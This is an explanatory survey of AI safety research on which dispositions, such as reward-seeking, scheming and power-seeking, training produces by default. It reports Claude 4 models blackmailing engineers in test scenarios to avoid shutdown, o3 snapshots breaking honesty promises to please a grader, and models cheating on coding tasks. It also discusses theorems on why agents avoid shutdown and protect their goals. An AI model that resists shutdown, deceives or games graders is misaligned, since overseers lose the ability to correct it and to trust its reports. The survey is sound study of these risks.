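# Which dispositions AI training produces by default, and which must be deliberately designed for

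## What it means for a disposition to arise by default

In AI safety, a disposition is an AI system's stable tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations, including ones that never came up in its training. For instance, a system may tend to refuse to help with burglaries, flatter users, or look for ways to cheat on tests. Developers train a modern system by adjusting the parameters of a neural network, the billions of numbers that together determine its output, until it does well on a very large set of examples. The system's dispositions result from those parameters, not from code that someone wrote line by line.

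Some researchers argue that almost any way of training a capable system would lead it to seek power, pursue reward or behave like a human character, but that it would faithfully adopt human values only if developers aimed for that. Others expect a system trained on human writing to pick up a good deal of human decency in the process. Both groups talk about what training produces "by default", a phrase that can mean several different things.

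### Many policies fit the same data

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) considers two settings of a network's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, whose policies score equally well on the training data but lead to different behavior on later inputs. The training score gives no reason to prefer either. According to the paper, which one training produces depends on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learning process more likely to reach one solution than another when both fit the data.

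D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare underspecification to a set of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, which has many exact solutions. They tested the kinds of image, medical and language systems that companies deploy, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed. Versions with equivalent scores on held-back data from the training source behaved differently on tests designed to probe them outside that source.

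*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the standard example, in which a video game agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin but learned to go to the end of the level instead. The reward was correct, but collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level nearly always went together in training. Shah and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which an agent was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and was accompanied by a bot that knew the order. Following the bot worked every time. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated obstacles skilfully, but it followed the bot and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its own past reward. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it just got stuck. Of these two failures, only following the bot shows the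 kind of disposition at issue here, a competent tendency to do something the designers did not intend.

Developers may assume that a model's good behaviour will carry over to new situations, and that it will survive when they connect the model to a scaffold, the surrounding software through which it uses tools and takes actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) separates these two assumptions and treats the second as the more neglected. Testing helps check both but cannot cover everything. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

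### Where each stage of training leaves room

Developers build current language models in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses most of the computing time. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models released with their data and code. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, a stage called "midtraining", and then on long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training for the larger model.

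Predicting how a story continues requires some model of what its characters believe and want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term "personas" for the characters a network learns to simulate. The training text contains both patient tutors and con artists, and the network must simulate both to predict it well. Pretraining therefore does not determine which persona the network will simulate when it later answers customers.

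Fine-tuning narrows the choice by continuing training on demonstrations of an assistant responding well, and some developers add documents that describe the assistant they want. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that all training after pretraining aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values its models should have. But demonstrations cover only some situations. The Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to training data that did not match the tests. Most of the data meant to teach good conduct was ordinary chat, while the tests had the model using tools on its own. They hypothesise that in situations such data do not cover, a model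 reverts to expectations from pretraining about how an AI in such a story would act. In one scenario, misconduct was considerably more frequent when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits the hypothesis but does not prove it.

Demonstrations don't fully determine a model's disposition even in the situations they cover, because the same good action can be taken for different reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced scenarios much like the tests and did not take the unethical option. The model's rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

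In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader (often a program or another model) scores its attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The grader scores what the model produces, so two motives that lead to the same output get the same reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a way to distinguish such motives. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and fine-tuned copies on invented documents about what the grader rewards. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were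 40% and 24%. These figures are not for the o3 released to the public, but they show how much a model's behavior can depend on a belief about the grader that ordinary training never tests.

The stages also interact, because what a model learns in one stage can affect how it generalises from the next. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world of trading ships in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. They midtrained one version of their model on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow an egalitarian charter, and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both versions on the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same crew. On new cases where the two conflicted, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximised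 profit 92% of the time.

The difference was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations, 2% of the total, with examples favouring the opposite motive, charter-following in the first version dropped to 13% and profit-maximising in the second to 46%. In conversation, the charter-trained model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The training method used in the last stage also mattered. With another model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over a control when demonstrations came afterwards, but by only 8% when reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning replaced them. Most of these conditions were tested with a single training run in one artificial setting, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact percentages.

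### Generic and targeted dispositions

A training recipe is the full set of choices that produces a model: architecture, data, objectives, reward signals, the order of the stages and the random seed. A disposition is generic if it appears with high probability under most recipes in a stated class. It is targeted if it appears only when someone chooses or searches for a recipe in order to produce it. Many dispositions fall between these extremes, appearing under a fair number of recipes that nobody chose in order to produce them.

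Calling a disposition "default" or "designed" means little without specifying the class of training setups. In the constitution, Anthropic predicts that Claude will "by default" think in human concepts because so much of what it learned from was written by people. That prediction doesn't apply to a network that has only ever played Go. A small experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that episode length can matter too. Their agents collected apples while monsters chased them, and could pick up shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. Hoarding shields therefore looks like a default for agents trained on short episodes, but not for agents trained only on longer ones.

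"Most recipes" is also ambiguous. It could mean most of the recipes anyone could write down, or most of those that developers are at all likely to use, and a disposition might be common under one reading and rare under the other. The second reading is the useful one for forecasting what companies will build.

A targeted disposition can still be easy to instill. In the trading-ship experiment, 164 well-chosen examples were enough to instill the profit motive. A generic disposition, likewise, may be easy to remove once developers know about it. A single system can also have both kinds of disposition. Nearly every training recipe in a class might produce a system that pursues goals persistently, while the target content of those goals (what they are about, such as human welfare or the reward number) varies with small details of the data.

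### Possible, common and likely

People arguing about defaults often conflate three claims: that a system with some property could exist, that a large share of possible systems have it, and that the training that developers actually use would probably produce it.

Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. Its behaviour shifted by an average of 86 percentage points toward whatever it believed the grader wanted, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This example shows that training on cheating can produce a strongly reward-seeking model, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training does.

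Calling a property common requires a set to count over. D'Amour and colleagues supply a natural candidate, the set of all predictors that a given training process could return with nearly equal scores. The share of that set with the property equals the probability of getting the property only if training is equally likely to pick each predictor. D'Amour and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, which is a weaker claim. The starting values and the size of the training steps can make some predictors more likely than others. Researchers disagree about whether the share is still decent evidence about the probability.

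### Prior times fit

A simple formula keeps the influences apart. For a disposition D and a recipe r,

P(D | r) ∝ prior_r(D) × fit_r(D)

The prior is how likely the recipe is to reach the disposition, leaving aside the disposition's effect on training performance. The fit is the advantage the disposition gets from selection pressure, the process by which training strengthens or weakens a disposition depending on how well the behaviour it causes performs. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each candidate's probability is its prior times its fit, divided by the total for all candidates so that the probabilities add up to one. Marks and colleagues describe something close to this in words, saying that each training example makes some hypotheses about the assistant's character more likely and others less likely.

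This example compares three candidates, using invented numbers. An AI with intended motives tries to do what its developers want. A reward-seeker pursues reward for its own sake. It is one kind of fitness-seeker, an AI that wants reward or some other close cause of being kept and deployed. A schemer performs well in training as a means to a goal it wants to pursue later. Suppose their priors are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the reward is flawed, say because a program can pass its tests by cheating. The reward-seeker and the schemer both exploit the flaw, so each gets a fit of 20, while the AI with intended motives gets 1. Multiplying each prior by its fit gives 0.90, 1.80 and 0.20, which sum to 2.90.

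| Invented case | Intended motives | Reward-seeking | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward; priors 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| Flawless reward (equal fits); same priors | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Flawed reward; priors 0.99, 0.009, 0.001 | 83% | 15% | 2% |

A flawless reward does not change the priors or remove a reward-seeker that behaves perfectly. Højmark and colleagues raise this difficulty about real training, where a model that correctly anticipates the grader gives the process nothing to penalise. Reward-seeking also stays nine times as likely as scheming in every row, because the two have equal fit and selection cannot separate them. Cutting the priors on both unwanted motives by a factor of ten, with the reward still broken, lowers their combined share from 69% to about 17%. With a twentyfold advantage, these motives must have a combined prior below 1 in 21 for intended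 motives to end up more likely.

The trading-ship results fit this picture fairly well. When the demonstrations were equally consistent with both motives, the motive from midtraining prevailed, so midtraining in effect set the prior for the next stage. A few conflicting examples then overturned it, which is less surprising if advantages compound. If each of the 164 examples multiplied the odds by just 1.05 (another invented figure), together they would multiply them by about 3,000.

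Real training may not compound so neatly, and the formula has a more basic flaw: it assumes a model ends up with exactly one disposition, whereas models blend them. After the 2% change, the charter-trained model still sometimes followed the charter, but less often as the charter's choice became more expensive. The formula also gives no way to measure a prior or a fit. It is mainly useful for identifying where people disagree.

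### Four views and five disputes

On one view, the goals that humans would be glad to see pursued are a tiny part of all the goals a mind could have, so training without a precise aim will miss them. On another, capable agents seek power whatever their goals, because power and survival help with nearly anything. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues similarly that highly capable systems with misaligned goals would probably gather resources and avoid shutdown. On a third view, training produces whatever motives cause the behaviour it rewards. On a fourth, the prior from pretraining matters most, and AI assistants will inherit human-like characters from the text they were pretrained on.

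People who hold these views disagree on five points. The first is whether counting possible minds helps predict what training produces. The second is which solutions neural network training favours, a question that some approach through formal measures of simplicity. The third is whether a model learns a broad trait, such as general malice or general honesty, more easily than a narrow habit. The fourth is whether developers can easily teach complex human values by pointing to what a model has already learned. The fifth is measurement, specifically which training recipes to sample and what to count as the same disposition in two different models.

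## The view that good goals are rare among possible goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like today's methods, would pursue goals that people would find worthless. Their argument draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They argue that a mind can have almost any goal, that very few of those goals lead to a future people would be glad of, and that rewarding good behaviour in training is too imprecise to select those few. The argument doesn't depend on AI being naturally hostile.

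### A wide space of minds

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures all human minds as a small, tight cluster in mind design space, the set of all possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, but their brains had the same layers and the same types of neuron. An AI need not share these features. Yudkowsky (2008) writes in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He calls "What will AIs be like?" a trick question, because it treats everything outside the human cluster as a single kind of thing.

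Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill is as useful for counting the grains of sand on a beach as for curing a disease. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

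Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent system could still have a goal like counting sand, despite the common objection that a truly intelligent being would notice that this is pointless. He could cite David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if there are moral truths, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a system could be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly around this preference.

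The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that it doesn't imply that any particular goal is easy to install. Someone who thinks friendly AI will be easy can accept the thesis in full. If good values were little more complicated than "make diamonds", developers might install them without much trouble, however many other goals were possible. The pessimistic case therefore also needs a claim about how complicated human values are.

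### Values with no short description

In *Complexity of value*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom and adventure. He argues that the other items can be reduced to happiness only for an agent with weak influence over the world, which might promote freedom because freer people tend to be happier. A very powerful agent that wanted only happiness would skip freedom and make a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness.

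He contrasts values with the search for truth, which has a simple core, a preference for hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped human brains to find fruit and avoid snakes, yet the same brains later worked out general relativity. If values have no comparable core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may fail on a fourth, different kind.

The entry also gives a general reason to doubt that a clever principle will compress the list. Most long strings of bits have no shorter description, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. (The entry gives this figure for ten bytes, but the fraction for ten bytes is far smaller.) This argument is weaker than it looks, because human values came out of evolution and culture and may have regularities that a randomly chosen string lacks.

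Complexity in this sense applies to goals that someone would have to write out in full. Yudkowsky explicitly allows for indirect approaches, such as an AI that learns what people want by studying them. A model that already knows a lot about people might need a much shorter description of the goal.

### How much it matters to miss a piece

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* gives reasons to think that coming close to a complicated target isn't good enough, which makes the complexity more worrying. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but doesn't dislike boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind cares about the feeling of discovery or of love, but not about whether anything has been discovered or anyone loved. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure such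 a mind is possible. On Arbital he gives a numerical example, in which an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value rather than the 95% one might expect.

Whether this is plausible depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of twenty components. A future that scored 0 on one and 1 on the rest would be worth 0.95 if its total value were the average of the scores, but 0 if it were their product. Yudkowsky's examples fit the product, but he claims only that some components work this way.

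Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, suspects that the reasoning proves too much. In a comment on Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he imagines a copy of himself who differs only in valuing coffee at $40 a month, and asks whether the two would be at odds if one became powerful. That seems unlikely, so some differences in values must be harmless. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith accepts that small flaws matter in a system that pursues long-term goals and optimises for them extremely hard, but he thinks developers should aim instead for AI that follows instructions safely, which leaves much more room for error.

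Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that developers needn't list every human desire, because an AI could in theory be motivated to do what people mean. But they think "people" and "what they mean" are also easy to get wrong. An AI that cared a little about free people getting what they want might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They say these are illustrations, not predictions. Carlsmith's limited point still holds, because an AI that stops when told to gives people a chance to correct a slightly wrong goal.

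### The arithmetic of a blind draw

An entry on the LessWrong Wiki, also titled *Complexity of value*, moves from complexity to rarity in one step: since human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a random AI is highly unlikely to maximise them. A short calculation shows what this involves. Suppose that specifying a goal takes k yes-or-no choices, or bits, and that each bit is equally likely to come out either way, whatever the others do. Then the chance of getting them all right is

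P(hit) = ½ × ½ × … × ½ = 2⁻ᵏ

For k = 10, this is 1 in 1,024. For k = 100, it is about 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰, so a process that drew a billion goals every second since the Big Bang would have roughly a 1 in 3,000 chance of hitting the target even once. Yudkowsky's imaginary 1,000-byte specification is 8,000 bits long.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that nothing favours the right setting. If training makes each bit come out right with probability p, the chance of getting all k bits right is pᵏ.

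| Bits needed | Each bit right 50% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1 in 38,000 | 37% |

The bits must also be independent. If settling one bit tends to settle twenty others, as it might when one trait produces many kinds of behaviour, the effective k is much smaller.

Finally, this calculation counts only a perfect match as success. If up to ten of the 100 bits can be wrong, a blind draw still succeeds only about once in 65 quadrillion tries. But if each bit has a 90% chance of being right, the same allowance raises the chance of success from 1 in 38,000 to about 58%. So the fragility of value matters most when training is fairly well aimed, because without any aim, complexity alone makes success hopeless.

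Nobody in this debate thinks developers draw goals at random. The calculation shows how much training has to narrow the range of possible goals, but not how much it does. Whether such counts predict anything about real training is also the central question in a dispute over schemers.

### "Every mind" and "some mind"

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the size of mind design space. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes that designing a mind involves at least a billion binary choices, which gives at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs. A claim that every possible mind has some property then has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has the property has that many chances to be true. This is good reason to doubt claims that all sufficiently intelligent beings are kind, or that none could be.

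The fact that some possible minds are kind and others are not doesn't establish how common kindness is. Suppose a billion binary choices specify a mind's design. If a property requires 100 of those choices to go a particular way, 2^999,999,900 designs have it, but they make up only 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ of the total. If it requires just one, half of all designs have it. In both cases, "every mind has it" is false and "some mind has it" is true.

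The Arbital entry acknowledges that one can still ask what most minds are like. It adds that if most minds have a property people dislike, designers may still be able to find an unusual one that lacks it. The point about quantifiers therefore supports the possibility of a friendly AI as much as the possibility of a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky has to appeal to the complexity of value to argue that friendly AIs are rare.

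### What selection for reproduction produced

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to human evolution, in which an optimisation process produced intelligent beings. Natural selection favours genes with high inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of themselves they leave through an organism's own offspring and those of its relatives. Yet people use contraception, and few try to have as many descendants as they can.

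In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky explains how this happened. Animals can't foresee that eating fat in autumn will help them survive the winter and breed in spring, but those that found fat tasty left more offspring. Selection built up many such rewards, for food, sex, status and helping siblings, each of which correlated with reproduction in the ancestral environment. When humans later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed. Rebuilding the brain around a single explicit goal of reproduction would have been a far larger change than adding planning to the existing rewards.

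The 2025 book applies the analogy to AI in a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Its supplement gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, or more likely a mixture of many such preferences. All of these lead to a red barn in training, but they lead to different results once the AI is smarter and has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to sperm and egg banks, which offer people a cheap way to have many more genetic offspring but attract far less competition than Ivy League universities.

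Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that many people do want children by arguing, in *A lot of people want kids*, that this isn't the same as wanting to spread one's genes. They expect that many parents would eventually let doctors replace a child's DNA with other molecular machinery if that prevented all disease. In his 2022 essay, Soares considers it uncontroversial that humans don't maximise genetic fitness. He distinguishes this from the stronger claim that a future run by an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would not be particularly good. Evolutionary history directly supports the first claim, but the second also depends on something like the fragility of value.

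Turner draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same history. Humans did end up with human values, so at least one kind of learning system acquires them readily. He thinks the complexity of a set of values probably depends on the system learning them.

### The reply from Mechanize, and the answers to it

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize attack the analogy between evolution and AI training in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training one algorithm that then trains another, a process they would expect to produce surprises. They think a person's learning within one lifetime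 is a closer parallel to AI training. For example, someone raised in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that evolution had no chance to select against a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas developers who see an AI doing something unwanted can penalise it.

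In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the difference between genomes and parameters, but argue that it makes AIs less likely to turn out genuinely friendly. The human genome is about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and had no room for complete instructions on when lying is advantageous. Genes that made people genuinely friendly were a simpler way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so making an AI seem friendly depends less on making it actually friendly.

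This answer weakens the analogy between evolution and AI training. If the narrowness of the genome helps explain why humans are sometimes honest, then evolution and gradient descent differ in a way that affects which motives they produce, and the human case is a poor guide to what AI training will do. The human case still shows that optimising for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things. The answer also depends on gradient descent having only a weak bias toward simple solutions, which needs to be tested by experiment.

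Fine control over parameters doesn't settle the question either, because training may still fail to separate two motives that lead to the same behaviour. In the trading-ship experiment, a few conflicting examples were enough to shift the result. This supports Barnett and colleagues, but only if developers notice the ambiguity in time.

Barnett and colleagues also object that no observation seems to count against the theory. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and rarely find them plotting murder. Barnett and colleagues compare the suggestion that this friendliness might be an act to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

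In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good behaviour in ordinary chats is weak evidence that an AI is kind, because developers trained for that behaviour. If a kind AI and an AI with strange drives would both behave well 99% of the time, a pleasant conversation doesn't distinguish them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at unusual cases, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, or ChatGPT feeding users' delusions although it can explain in the abstract why that is harmful.

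Barnett and colleagues respond that flattery, cheating and blackmail are distinctly human failings, so the list fits "human drives" better than alien ones. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line rebuttal on LessWrong, S.K. argues that GPT-4o's fixation on spirals is harder to explain in human terms, and that human drives have also led to genocide. Most of the cases on the list fit either theory. They show that training often fails to produce the intended drives, but not that the resulting drives are alien.

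### What the view predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI's preferences to be "practically impossible to predict" and very unlikely to match human ones. If they are right, having some unintended goal is a generic disposition, but having any particular one is not.

Developers could partially test this view by training many models with different data and random seeds, then comparing their choices in situations very unlike those in training. It would fit the view if the models diverged widely, and count against it if they kept converging on recognisably human values without anyone having aimed for that. Yudkowsky and Soares could still doubt that much more capable systems would converge in the same way.

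Bostrom describes two ways in which an AI's final goal could be predictable. Its designers might be skilled enough to install the goal they chose, or they might copy a human brain closely enough for the copy to inherit its motives. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that developers could in principle give an AI a goal they chose, but they doubt that present methods allow this, because those methods shape a model's behaviour without letting anyone specify its goals.

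## The view that capable agents seek power whatever their goals

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can predict what an advanced AI will want, but some of its behavior might still be predictable. People with very different ambitions save money and look after their health, because both help with most plans. Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as power and survival, are useful for a wide range of final goals. Those who accept it expect capable AIs to seek power by default, even if their final goals have nothing to do with power.

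### The informal argument

Steve Omohundro argued for this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in 2012. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reviews the means that they and later writers have proposed as useful for most goals. The most obvious is survival, since an agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once it has been destroyed. An agent also has reason to protect its goals. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would try to stop anyone from changing it to want as few as possible, because it would expect the change to lead to fewer paperclips. Money, information, computing power and open options are also useful for most goals. Tarsney thinks many, if not all, of these means amount to forms of power.

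Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make agents more likely to achieve their final goals, across many different goals and circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such values. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that such an argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means. It could mean raising the probability of achieving the goal, but philosophers have proposed other accounts. Researchers who study the subject formally mostly avoid the issue by asking how much expected value an agent could obtain.

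Other sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, suspect that people who worry about power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto them. A mathematical result could help by showing whether agents would tend to seek power without such instincts.

### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives every state a number. An optimal policy collects as much total reward as possible, counting later rewards at a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. At γ = ½, each step of delay halves a reward's value, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

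Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the value an agent could attain from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V* is the greatest total discounted reward an agent could collect under R starting from s, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

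Imagine an agent at a fork. Turning left takes it to room A, where it must stay forever. Turning right takes it to a hallway with doors to rooms B, C and D, and it must stay in whichever room it enters. Suppose each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in room A gets ½ on average. An agent in the hallway can pick the best of three rooms, and the largest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so it gets ¾ on average. The agent therefore has more power in the hallway than in room A, and turning right "seeks power" in this technical sense.

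### How "most" goals favour open options

A patient agent gets nearly all its reward from the room where it ends up, so it heads for the best one. If all four rewards come from the same continuous distribution, independently, each room is equally likely to be the best:

P(right) = P(B, C or D is best) = ¾

An agent that cares only about the next step compares the reward in room A with the reward in the hallway. If the hallway's reward is drawn from the same distribution as room A's, this agent turns right only half the time. How strongly an agent favors keeping its options open therefore depends on how far ahead it plans.

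Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't rely on a particular way of drawing rewards, so they used permutations, which reassign the same rewards among the states. An agent whose goal assigns 10 to A, 3 to B, 2 to C and 1 to D turns left. These four numbers can be arranged among the rooms in 24 ways. A gets the 10 in only 6 of them, and the other 18 favour turning right.

A reward function's orbit is the full set of its rearrangements. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first as favour the second. The proof pairs each arrangement that favours left with one that favours right, by swapping the rewards of A and B. No two arrangements get the same partner, so those favouring left can't outnumber those favouring right. The same reasoning works in many larger worlds where the futures reachable after one action include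 a relabelled copy of those reachable after another.

### Uneven rewards

The ¾ chance of turning right depends on drawing every room's reward from the same distribution. Suppose A's reward is instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, while the others still range from 0 to 1. Half the time, A's reward exceeds 1 and beats all the others. The rest of the time, all four rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so A is best with probability ¼. A is therefore best with probability ½ + ½ × ¼ = 5/8, and the chance of turning right drops to 3/8.

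| How the four rewards arise | Chance that right is best |
|---|---|
| Independent draws, all between 0 and 1 | 3/4 |
| The same, but A ranges from 0 to 2 | 3/8 |
| A and B are independent; C and D always match B | 1/2 |
| A designer rewards a single room, and picks A 90% of the time | 1/10 |

These figures are consistent with the theorem, which also covers orbits of whole distributions. In the second row, someone could give the wider range to B, C or D instead of A. Each of those three distributions makes right the better choice with probability 7/8, so right is still more likely to be the better choice under three of the four distributions. But a designer who wants the agent to enter A isn't choosing among the four at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be likelier in practice than others. They also point out that designers usually try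 to specify a good reward function, though Turner and colleagues think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Shutdown, and power as a detour

One of their results is that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises long-run average reward won't settle permanently in any one given state if it has several others to settle in. For a robot in a room, this means only that it probably won't idle forever on one particular spot. The result matters more for shutdown, because an agent that can't leave the shutdown state must avoid entering it to end up anywhere else. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Death leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival keeps thousands of other final situations available. Most reward functions over the game's screens therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few resemble the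 game's real scoring system.

Optimal action does not by definition favour states with more power. In one counterexample, the more powerful state (power ¾) gives access to three end states, and the less powerful state (power ⅔) gives access to two of the same three. Yet passing through the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of goals. For the other two-thirds, the less powerful state offers a shorter route to the best end state.

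Turner and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Real-world agents rarely see the whole state of their surroundings, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The theorems also don't establish when an agent that keeps its own options open will take power away from others.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner later extended the theorems to agents that are far from optimal. In his analysis, the tendency to seek power depends on whether someone can redirect the agent by changing its goal, a property he calls retargetability. At the fork, even an agent that always entered the worst room would turn right ¾ of the time, because the worst room is equally likely to be any of the four. An agent that accepted any good enough room, or chose the best of a few random plans, could show a similar tendency, but an agent that turned left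 whatever its goal would not.

This removes the need for perfect optimisation, but it doesn't establish which goals training produces. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to address that question in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training in effect picks it at random from all the reward functions for which the agent's training behaviour was optimal. Under these simplifying assumptions, a trained agent would probably avoid shutdown in new situations.

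Turner disputes the assumptions behind this view. He cites a network he and others studied that moved a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area in the top right corner. Many reward functions fit that training perfectly but could reward anything in other mazes, so a random pick among them would rarely produce a mouse that seeks either cheese or the corner. The real network tended to go to the top right and look for cheese once there. Turner had predicted roughly this, based on the idea that networks develop motives tied to whatever accompanied reward in the past.

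Krakovna replied that she had not meant to predict the particular goal. She argued that motives tied to past reward would probably also favour power, since power helps an agent obtain most of what training rewarded. Turner accepted that power-seeking might follow from the assumptions, and still thought it reasonably likely, but he maintained that the assumptions were improbable. By then he had become much more critical of his own work. He wrote that he regretted spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking theorems, because they encouraged readers to think of reward as what a trained network wants. He has also said that he is still proud of the first paper within its scope.

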